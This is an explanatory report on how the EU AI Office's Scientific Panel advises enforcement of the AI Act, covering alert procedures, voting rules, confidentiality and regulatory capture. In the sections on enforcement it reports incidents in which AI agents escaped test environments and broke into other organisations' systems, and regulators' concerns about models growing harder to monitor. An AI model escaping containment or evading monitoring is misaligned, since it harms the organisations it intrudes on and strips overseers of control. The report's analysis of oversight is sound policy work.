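# Keeping scientific advisers on frontier AI enforcement independent of AI companies

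## What the advisory body is and whose rules it helps enforce

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the European Union, these models fall under the AI Act, a 2024 law that places binding duties on the companies that provide them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those duties through its AI Office. Since June 2026, the AI Office has had a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts to advise it. The Act requires these experts to be independent of the companies whose models they help judge.

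That requirement is hard to meet because many of the people who know frontier models best have at some point worked for the companies, tested models for them or taken their money. Regulators of medicines, food, pollution and company audits have struggled with the same problem for decades, and the EU's panel now faces it in AI.

### What the AI Act demands, and what the Commission can do about it

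Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI model and places it on the market. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, a measure of total computing effort). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. Its criteria include the number of parameters, dataset size and the number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

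Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include cyberattacks, incidents with nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material, and AI that escapes human control, manipulates people or endangers their fundamental rights.

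Most of the large providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to punish providers that ignore them since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists its powers: it can request information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. The evaluations can extend to a model's source code, according to Lawfare's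 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Fines go up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum is the 3 percent figure. The Next Web reports that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request, wherever it is headquartered.

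So far the Commission has kept to its milder enforcement measures. It prefers to talk informally with providers about how they assess and reduce risk, in what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and uses its formal powers where the talks fall short. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked about security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

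In early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned in October whether the Act covers such escapes, and this remains unsettled. Article 55 includes risks that stem from a model's development, which supports covering them. But the definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the market, and a company may well lose control of a model that it has not yet released.

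### Why the enforcer needs outsiders

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models in line with the state of the art, which changes as research advances. To judge whether a provider has done this properly, officials need to know current evaluation methods and cannot rely on a rulebook written two years ago.

Few people have this knowledge, and public institutions struggle to match what companies pay them. Just before enforcement began, the Croatian news site tportal, citing Politico, reported that the unit supervising the most advanced models had 37 officials. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU telecoms policy, but no direct experience in AI safety.

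The companies also have most of the information. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity, but still had no access to it. The Commission has since gained the legal power to demand access, and it is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of Heise's reporting by the German trade site etailment.

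Officials with access to a model still cannot see what goes on inside a laboratory. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that providers had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked the overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO, a Portuguese business newspaper, reported her remarks in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

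The people best able to check a frontier company's claims have often learned their trade by working for such a company, testing its models under contract or doing research on its grants. A regulator that excludes them all may end up with independent advisers who miss what matters, while one that includes them risks that old loyalties, present income or hopes of future work will bias the advice, or that outsiders will believe they do. The AI Office already faces this problem with its own staff. Simon Möller, its lead on AI safety, came from Google, and Wout Schellaert, who has since left, had earlier run safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside contractor. The Act adds to the difficulty because, as Virkkunen describes it, very capable models must be tested by external experts, so providers have to seek help from the same small pool from which the regulator wants to draw independent advisers.

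### The Scientific Panel

The panel's legal basis is Article 68 of the AI Act, which obliges the Commission to set up a body of independent experts to support enforcement. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel's size, selection and procedures. Paragraph 3 of the EU AI Act's *Article 68* gives the panel these tasks:

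- alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks from general-purpose models at EU level;
- helping to develop tools, templates and methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks (standard tests that allow comparison between models);
- advising on whether a model counts as one with systemic risk, and on the classification of other general-purpose models and systems;
- supporting national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product rules in each member state, at their request and in cross-border work;
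- supporting the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, through which the Commission reviews contested national measures against an AI system.

The panel advises and supports enforcement, but the Commission decides whether to open a case, order a change or impose a fine. A majority of the panel can issue a formal warning that the AI Office must assess. A member who leads a task can ask a provider for information if enough colleagues back the request. The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

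The call for applications ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025. The European Commission asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, expertise in areas such as model evaluation, risk assessment, cybersecurity or the measurement of computing power, and independence from any AI provider. A spokesman for the Technical University of Ostrava, two of whose researchers won places, said that more than 1,000 experts applied. His figure, reported in the Czech newspaper Metro, did not come from the Commission. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in a press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The body has 60 members, the most the regulation allows.

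The regulation provides for the panel to include one to three nationals of each EU member state and of each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area but not the EU. The minimum does not apply if no suitable candidate comes forward or if meeting it would leave gaps in expertise. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. They hold 49 of the 60 on the European Commission's published list, one more than required. Every EU member state has at least one national on the panel, as do Norway and Iceland, but Liechtenstein has none. The other eleven members are two nationals each from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

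The quota is based on nationality, not place of work. The Alessandro Abate listed as Italian appears to be the Oxford professor whom the AI Office has also appointed as its Lead Scientific Adviser. If so, one of the 60 independent experts also holds a post with the office that the panel advises.

Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their employers. Most work in academia, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. During their term, they may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Under the regulation, the Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair.

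The panel had first met by early August. It met again on 9 October 2026 in a special session on the loss-of-control incidents. The agenda also covered the monitorability of models (how far people can still follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

### A separate forum for industry

The press release of 1 June also announced a second body, the Advisory Forum. Its members come from industry, including small firms and start-ups, as well as from academia and civil society. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have a permanent role, as do the standardisation bodies. The Forum advises on a broad range of questions about the Act, including technical standards and implementation problems, whereas the panel concentrates on general-purpose models and their risks.

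The two bodies also handle interests in opposite ways. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* records that the Forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026, one to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views. The first is an executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese data-analytics company, and the second is a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation. Forum members can represent an interest openly because other members can answer them. Members of the Scientific Panel do not represent anyone, and the panel has no opposing side to correct a member's bias, so the value of its advice depends far more on each member's independence.

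### Three kinds of work for expert bodies

Governments use expert bodies on AI for quite different purposes, and the pressure on the experts differs accordingly.

One purpose of a scientific advisory body is to assess evidence, and the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to do this. Its 40 members review existing research and report to governments every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its summary report may be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it, and no enforcement case against a company depends on the report.

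The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models with its own technical staff. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that only the institute had been able to test Mythos directly, while EU authorities knew very little about the model. The institute has no statutory power to demand a model, so it needs the companies' consent, which gives it a non-financial reason to stay on good terms with them.

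The EU's panel supports enforcement, which a scientific body can do only where there are binding rules. Such rules are new for frontier models, and tportal described the AI Office's unit as the world's first permanent regulatory structure for applying them to the most powerful models. The panel's advice can feed into a case against a named company, which could lose access to the EU market and up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Such a company has much more to gain from a friendly adviser than from a friendly line in a UN report. If the decision goes against it, it also has a strong reason to search the advisers' backgrounds for ties to its competitors.

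## How scientific advice enters an enforcement case

The Scientific Panel has two formal ways to prompt an enforcement case. It can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a particular model, or it can ask the Commission to demand information from the model's provider. Articles 90 and 91 of the AI Act create these powers, and the European Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025 sets the procedure for each.

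The Commission makes the final decision, so the advice's influence depends on how many advisers have to agree, which documents they may read, and whether anyone has to respond to them.

### Sending a qualified alert

Members can start work on an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of Article 90, they need reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. The first ground could cover a model that helps attackers break into hospital networks, and the second could cover a model whose training passed the computing threshold but whose provider never told the Commission.

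Suspicion is a fairly low standard, but it has to be low because the panel cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. The alert must still state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and give a contact point at the provider.

A majority of the panel's members must vote for the alert. The panel then sends the alert through a secure interface, where the panel can later correct, change or withdraw it. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use any of the enforcement powers in Articles 91 to 93. If it decides to use none of them, it must close the alert.

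If the AI Office goes ahead, it first informs the AI Board, where the member states sit. The panel's secretariat, in consultation with the chair, then appoints a rapporteur (the member who leads a task) and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. A successful alert therefore brings the panel back into the case later. It can also lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk, and the provider must then meet the duties in Article 55.

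The two-week deadline is less strict than it appears. It runs from when the AI Office receives a complete alert, and the office may ask for more information at any time before it decides. The alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives, and the regulation sets no limit on how often this can happen. The deadline also covers only the decision to start a case, so the AI Office can meet it by sending the provider a letter with questions on the fourteenth day, even if the case then takes a year.

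A bigger weakness is that the regulation doesn't require the AI Office to tell the panel why it has closed an alert, even though an alert is the panel's most serious step. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, and such a request needs the backing of only a third of the members. The AI Office may well still explain why it closed an alert.

### Asking for a company's documents

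The Commission can demand documents from a provider without the panel's help. Under Article 91(3), the panel can seek information that its members need for their tasks, such as developing an evaluation method or advising on how to classify a model.

Only a rapporteur can make such a request, and at least a third of the panel's members must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task could not go ahead if the request were refused, and that the material requested does not exceed what the task needs in amount, scope or detail. The AI Office then has two weeks, on the same terms as for an alert, to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account trade secrets and confidential business information. If it agrees to the request, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the formal request to the provider. If it disagrees, it must give the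 panel its reasons.

The necessity test could be hard to pass. A rapporteur has to justify access to documents without having seen them, and most scientific tasks can be done, if poorly, with published material. Suppose a member is reviewing how a company tests whether its agents can escape from a closed environment. The company's published safety report describes the tests, so the member could do the review without the internal logs, but the result would be far less reliable. The regulation does not specify how strictly to read "prevent". The AI Office can refuse access under a strict reading, but should grant it if the test is whether the member can do the task properly.

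Members may also have trouble getting documents at the start of a case. Under the regulation, the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur for each task, in consultation with the chair, but nothing clearly obliges it to appoint one when members prepare an alert on their own initiative. Without a rapporteur, they cannot use the formal route to documents that might support their suspicion.

When documents do arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people, can see them, and only for a set time that the AI Office can extend. Before giving access, the AI Office requires the rapporteur to declare that the material will be used only for the stated purpose and to describe how it will be kept confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

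This protects companies against leaks, but it makes an alert harder to agree on. If the three members find something alarming in a provider's files, they need 28 more votes from colleagues who have not read those files. They can vouch for their conclusion, but the access rules prohibit them from circulating the evidence. It is also unclear whether a rapporteur who obtained documents for the declared purpose of designing a benchmark could rely on them for an alert, so a careful rapporteur would name both purposes in the request.

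### Testing a model for the Commission

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation. It can require the provider to give access through a programming interface, which lets testers send the model large numbers of queries, or through other technical means.

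A member who accepts such an appointment works for the Commission as an evaluator while still belonging to the panel that advises it. The regulation partly addresses this overlap by requiring the Commission to assess whether the appointment could affect the member's ability to carry out a current panel task independently, impartially and objectively. If so, the member gives up that task and the Commission reassigns it. For instance, a rapporteur advising on a model's classification might have to hand over that job before testing the same model.

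The rule covers only tasks that the member already has, so it does not prevent someone who has evaluated a model from later voting on an alert about it. The evaluator may know the model better than anyone else on the panel, but would also be judging their own work. The regulation does not give the rest of the panel a right to see the evaluation results.

### Counting votes when members stand aside

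An alert needs votes from 31 of the 60 members, and an information request needs the support of 20. These thresholds are harder to reach when members recuse themselves because of a conflict of interest.

The regulation requires a majority "of the members", not of those who are present or vote. On a plain reading, a member who stands aside still counts towards the total, so standing aside has the same effect as voting against. If 12 of the 60 members stand aside, 31 of the remaining 48 must support the alert, raising the share of votes needed from 52 to 65 percent.

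| Members who stand aside | Members who can vote | Share needed for an alert (31 votes) | Share needed for a request (20 members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52% | 33% |
| 12 | 48 | 65% | 42% |
| 20 | 40 | 78% | 50% |
| 30 | 30 | impossible | 67% |

If each recusal lowered the total number of members, 12 recusals would reduce the votes needed for an alert to 25 and the supporters needed for a request to 16. A resignation probably does lower the total, since someone who has left is no longer a member.

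The count matters most in cases against the largest providers. They have employed, funded and commissioned more AI researchers than small companies, so a case against one is likely to produce more recusals. With this way of counting, a recusal rule meant to protect the panel from a company's influence would make it harder for the panel to warn about that company.

The panel's rules of procedure could settle the question. The regulation requires the panel to adopt these rules by a simple majority, on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement, and to publish them. The rules must cover voting, including voting by silence, where a proposal passes unless enough members object by a deadline. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, has the members' biographies, declarations of interest and signed commitments, but no rules of procedure.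 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Advisory Forum adopted its own rules on 16 November.

If silence counted as consent, an alert could pass with few active supporters, because the sixty members have other jobs and will not all answer every email. The rules would have to exclude recused members explicitly, or their silence would count in favour. An alert passed this way would also carry less weight with the AI Office, and with a court if the provider challenged the measures that followed. For information requests, voting by silence looks doubtful because the regulation requires that a third of the members "have authorised" the rapporteur.

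### What the panel has done since June 2026

The Commission began its first enforcement steps without an alert. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its powers over providers, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately briefed them on the incidents in which the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official as saying the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

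The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

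The panel became involved at its special meeting on 9 October, which Virkkunen opened by telling members about the August requests. Those requests covered, among other things, whether providers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The panel then contributed questions to the further requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

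The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary of a spokesperson's remarks. Monitorability had been on the agenda of the special meeting. The panel may have influenced this question, although the Commission has not said which questions came from panel members.

It also has not said whether the panel used its formal power to request information. The wording suggests that the panel did not, since members "contributed questions" to requests that the AI Office was sending anyway. Contributing questions is quicker than finding a rapporteur and 20 supporters, and it avoids the necessity test. But the formal route gives the rapporteur and contributors a way to see the answers. The regulation gives no such access to members who help informally, so they depend on the AI Office to share the answers.

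The panel first met in person on 23 November. The AI Office reported on its enforcement actions and the priorities for which it needed scientific input, and invited members to propose topics for future work. Members discussed the scope of their first projects, on evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. Almost six months after its appointment, the panel was still defining most of its work. The previous week, the chair and vice-chair had met the Advisory Forum and the AI Board to discuss how the bodies could work together.

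Neither the Commission's page on the panel nor its account of the November meeting mentions a qualified alert. The panel may still have sent one. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but it does not list alerts among the documents to publish.

It is also unclear how far the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic have gone. Euronews reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. In November, according to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible. Her remarks may mean that the Commission is still gathering facts and has not yet decided whether to go further.

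### What obliges an enforcer to heed advice

If an unelected expert panel could bind the Commission, the panel would in effect be the regulator. The usual compromise is to let the authority depart from scientific advice if it explains why.

The leading case in EU law is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, decided in 2002. Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark had banned it because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the product posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the Council banned it across the EU.

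The court upheld the ban. It held that the committee's opinion did not bind the EU institutions, because scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for exercising public authority. But an institution that disregards such an opinion must give specific reasons of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. The institutions had met this standard, partly because they could rely on some of the committee's analysis while rejecting its conclusion.

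The duty to answer scientific advice is easier to enforce against a regulator that goes further than its experts recommend than against one that ignores their warnings. If the Commission restricted a model after the panel had advised that it was safe, the provider could go to court and demand reasons of the quality that *Pfizer* requires. If the AI Office closed an alert without acting, hardly anyone could challenge that decision in court. The panel has no legal personality, and a member of the public would usually have to show that the decision concerned them directly and individually.

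Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for common air pollutants, and a committee of seven outside experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, reviews the science. When the EPA proposes a limit, it must also publish a summary of the committee's findings and recommendations and explain any important departure from them. Both health charities and oil companies can then use this material in court.

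Courts have sometimes enforced the duty. The committee had recommended an annual limit for fine particles of 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre, but the EPA kept the existing limit of 15. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), a federal appeals court sent the limit back to the agency because it had not adequately explained how that limit would protect public health. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), however, the same court accepted an ozone limit weaker than the committee had advised, partly because the committee had not made clear whether its recommendation rested on science or on a policy judgement.

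That distinction would matter to the EU's panel as well. If the panel reports in an alert that tests show a model can carry out specific attacks, the AI Office will find that harder to dismiss than an alert in which the panel calls the risk unacceptable, because the Office can fairly reply that it decides what is acceptable. However, the American rule concerns general limits, which the EPA proposes in public and opens to comment. A case against one company involves confidential evidence, and the authority may not want the company to know what it suspects.

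The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but it is free to overrule them. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared the committees' recommendations with the agency's later actions in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (2019). The FDA departed from the advice in 22 percent of cases. In about three-quarters of these, it was more restrictive than the committee, for example by refusing to approve a product that the experts had supported.

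The FDA chooses the questions and briefs the committee members, and both look at much the same data, so they would often agree even if the agency ignored the vote. The 78 percent agreement rate therefore does not mean that the committees determined 78 percent of the decisions. The direction of the disagreements is more informative, and it does not fit the idea that the agency mainly overrules its experts to please companies, at least for products it puts before a committee.

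Zhang and her colleagues could do this study because the FDA's committees generally meet and vote in public, and the agency's product decisions usually become known. Nobody outside the Commission could study the EU's panel this way if its alerts, and the decisions to close them, stay confidential.

### The dispute over deadlines, secrecy and refusals

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, raised some of these problems before the panel existed. In its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), a response to the draft regulation, Kris Shrishak objected that the AI Office could grant or refuse the panel's requests with no deadline and no public account of its decisions. He asked for a deadline for handling requests, for each decision to be published with its reasons, and for the passages that told the AI Office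 to weigh trade secrets to be removed.

The final text adopted the deadline, though in a form that lets the AI Office stop the clock.

The Commission did not adopt the proposal to publish decisions on the panel's requests. The panel receives the reasons when a request is refused, and the AI Office must regularly report to the AI Board on the requests it has received and its decisions. This gives member states some oversight, but not the public. There is a reasonable case for delaying publication, since a published decision could warn a provider that the panel is examining its model, or reveal which evidence the authorities lack. ICCL had allowed for this by asking for timely publication that would not harm the panel's ongoing work. The Commission could, for instance, have published refusals after six months with the sensitive parts redacted.

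The trade-secret passages also stayed. Shrishak argued that EU law already binds the panel's members to professional secrecy, so the AI Office should give them what they need and rely on that duty. Leaks are still a danger, because most members have other jobs in a small field, and a company cannot undo a leak once a competitor has learned how it trains its models. But the regulation addresses that danger at a later stage, when it restricts the files to three people and lets the AI Office refuse access on security grounds. Weighing trade secrets before the Commission has asked the provider for the documents gives the AI Office another reason to refuse but adds little protection, because at that point the documents would go only to the Commission, whose staff have their own duty of secrecy.

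## What capture of an advisory body means and how it happens

Access to documents is of little use if the advisers who read them already share the company's views. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned the Commission about this in September 2024, long before the panel had any members, in a two-page letter titled *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). The council argued that AI companies had spent years capturing academia to influence enforcers indirectly. Capture is a serious accusation, and people often make it loosely, about any decision that a company likes.

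### From bought rules to a claim that can be tested

The modern theory of capture begins with the economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. His examples included occupational licensing, which keeps newcomers out of a trade. Stigler thought researchers should infer a rule's true purpose from who gained and who lost by it.

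Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this method finds capture almost everywhere, because nearly every rule leaves somebody better off. They define capture more narrowly. Regulation, as written or as applied, must repeatedly move away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, and the industry must have brought this about on purpose. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

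- give an account of what the public interest required, clear enough for others to prove it wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Few accusations of capture meet this standard. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railroad regulator in the United States. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would increasingly adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in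 the matter expected this to happen.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed. That works fairly well for the EU's Scientific Panel, because Article 68 sets out its tasks and requires its members to be impartial and objective. On this reading, the panel serves the public interest when it gives the AI Office the answer the evidence supports. It would be captured if its advice repeatedly departed from the evidence in the providers' favour because providers had worked to bring that about.

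Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should, and strong when the public would be better off without the regulation. A weakly captured panel might leave out the findings most awkward for companies and still produce useful benchmarks. A strongly captured panel would do harm, since a company could present its silence as scientific clearance for a model. Olney saw the railroad commission as useful to the railroads in much the same way.

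Stigler worried mostly about rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules or their enforcement weakened. Corrosive capture is the likelier danger for a panel that can warn but not punish. It would consist largely of omissions, such as failing to draft an alert. Outsiders would struggle to detect these because they would have to know what an independent panel would have done.

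### Agreement, error and conflicts of interest

If the panel advises that a model does not pose systemic risk, as the provider hoped, and the tests support that advice, the panel has not been captured. Carpenter and Moss insist that neither a benefit to industry nor a motive proves capture by itself.

The panel could also be wrong without being captured. It might rely on a benchmark that underestimates how well a model finds security flaws in software, and so miss a real danger. Honest mistakes should favour providers in some cases and hurt them in others, so a long run of mistakes in the providers' favour would need explaining. But a panel that handles only a few cases a year would take many years to produce such a run.

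A conflict of interest is a risk of biased advice, and it exists before the expert has given any. An expert who holds shares in a provider may still advise honestly. Laws target conflicts because experts can list them on a form, whereas capture becomes visible, if at all, only after the advice has had its effect. But such laws exclude some honest experts and miss others who favour a company but have no ties to declare.

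The requirement of intent suits scholars better than people who design safeguards. Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead them to miss real cases, because they think false accusations are far more common. But advice that comes to favour companies by accident is as bad for the public as advice that companies have steered, so a government setting up a panel has good reason to guard against both.

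### Hard cases

An expert who has never had any tie to an AI company would pass any conflict-of-interest check, but her advice can still be captured if she bases it entirely on a provider's own test results. If the company chose those results to mislead her, and does so regularly, her advice is captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense, even though she has done nothing dishonest. If the tests were sound and the company reported everything fairly, she has reached the right answer. She cannot tell from the results alone which of these happened. To find out, she needs the raw data or tests of her own, which rules about personal ties do not provide.

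A former employee who has become a company's sharpest critic presents the reverse problem. He should declare his tie to the company, but he is plainly not captured by it. He may also know which internal tests it avoids running. Still, a grievance can distort judgement as much as loyalty can, and a provider facing a fine would be quick to point this out. There is a good case for keeping him on the panel and having him stand aside from decisions about that company.

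An adviser close to a rival of the company under investigation could do damage by being too strict. She might favour an evaluation method that the rival's models pass easily and the investigated company's do not. This fits the older theory of capture, in which one group of firms uses regulation against another. Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers it, because it requires only part of an industry to steer regulation. They would still want evidence that the rival had acted, since they criticise economists who inferred "predation" just from the fact that safety and environmental rules cost small firms more. Article 68 sensibly requires independence from *any* provider, so a member cannot defend a tie by saying that it is to a company other than the one under investigation.

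### Money, careers and access

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, the capture of academics in 10, information management in 9 and cultural capture through status in 7. The interviews record the impressions of a small group and do not show that any policy changed, so they are more useful as a guide to where to look for company influence.

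*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, gives three reasons to expect capture in AI: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in few hands. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies for help. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counters that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that many other groups whose income AI threatens, from lawyers to media companies, could also try to sway a regulator. The warning about other groups is fair for the EU, because Article 68 requires independence only from AI providers. But a media company, unlike an AI provider, does not hold the evidence needed to judge a frontier model.

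The most familiar route to capture is money, whether as a salary, a consulting fee, a research grant or the prospect of a job. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare how large technology companies fund universities with the methods of the tobacco industry. They argue that the funding improves a company's public image, influences universities' events and decisions, shapes what individual scientists study, and helps the company find sympathetic academics it can use later.

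Company influence on what scientists study may matter most for an advisory panel. If company grants have steered a field towards some risks and away from others, even an adviser with no grant will draw on a lopsided literature. However, Abdalla and Abdalla's argument relies heavily on comparing two industries' methods, and similar methods may not have had the same effect. Studies of votes on drug committees give more direct evidence on whether payments change advice.

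Companies can capture advisers through fear as well as through reward. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but backs down because an industry threatens political or legal retaliation. An AI researcher might worry about losing early access to a company's models, or free computing time, after signing a critical opinion.

Rules on members' ties to AI companies can address some causes of capture. A ban on employment and contracts removes current income from the companies, a required declaration reveals past grants, and a cooling-off period after service makes the prospect of a company job less tempting. These rules don't help researchers whose work depends on a company's goodwill, but public computing resources and a legal right to test models would.

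ICCL's letter called for a much stricter approach. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who says conflicts of interest have to be eliminated because nobody can manage them. ICCL expected the Commission to find enough excellent academics without conflicts, and suggested that experts with conflicts could sit on the Advisory Forum instead. This would be the cleanest solution if there were enough experts without conflicts. But ICCL also claimed that companies had captured academia, and to the extent that this is true, fewer suitable academics remain.

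### A shared way of seeing the problem

Advisers may take a company's side without gaining anything from it. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this "cultural capture". Regulators who often deal with an industry can adopt its assumptions and vocabulary without noticing, until they find it hard to imagine another approach. Kwak attributes this to the industry's status, personal relationships and regulators' tendency to identify with people who seem similar to them.

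Advisers on frontier AI could easily come to share the companies' outlook. Academic and company researchers often trained in the same departments and publish at the same conferences, and many academics think the leading laboratories are where the most exciting work happens. A panel with that outlook might assume that a model will be released and discuss only how to make the release safer, never asking whether the company should have trained the model at all.

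Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to this kind of capture as to any other. A shift in intellectual fashion counts only if firms deliberately caused it and it harmed the public. That is very hard to show, and most alleged cases will stay unproven.

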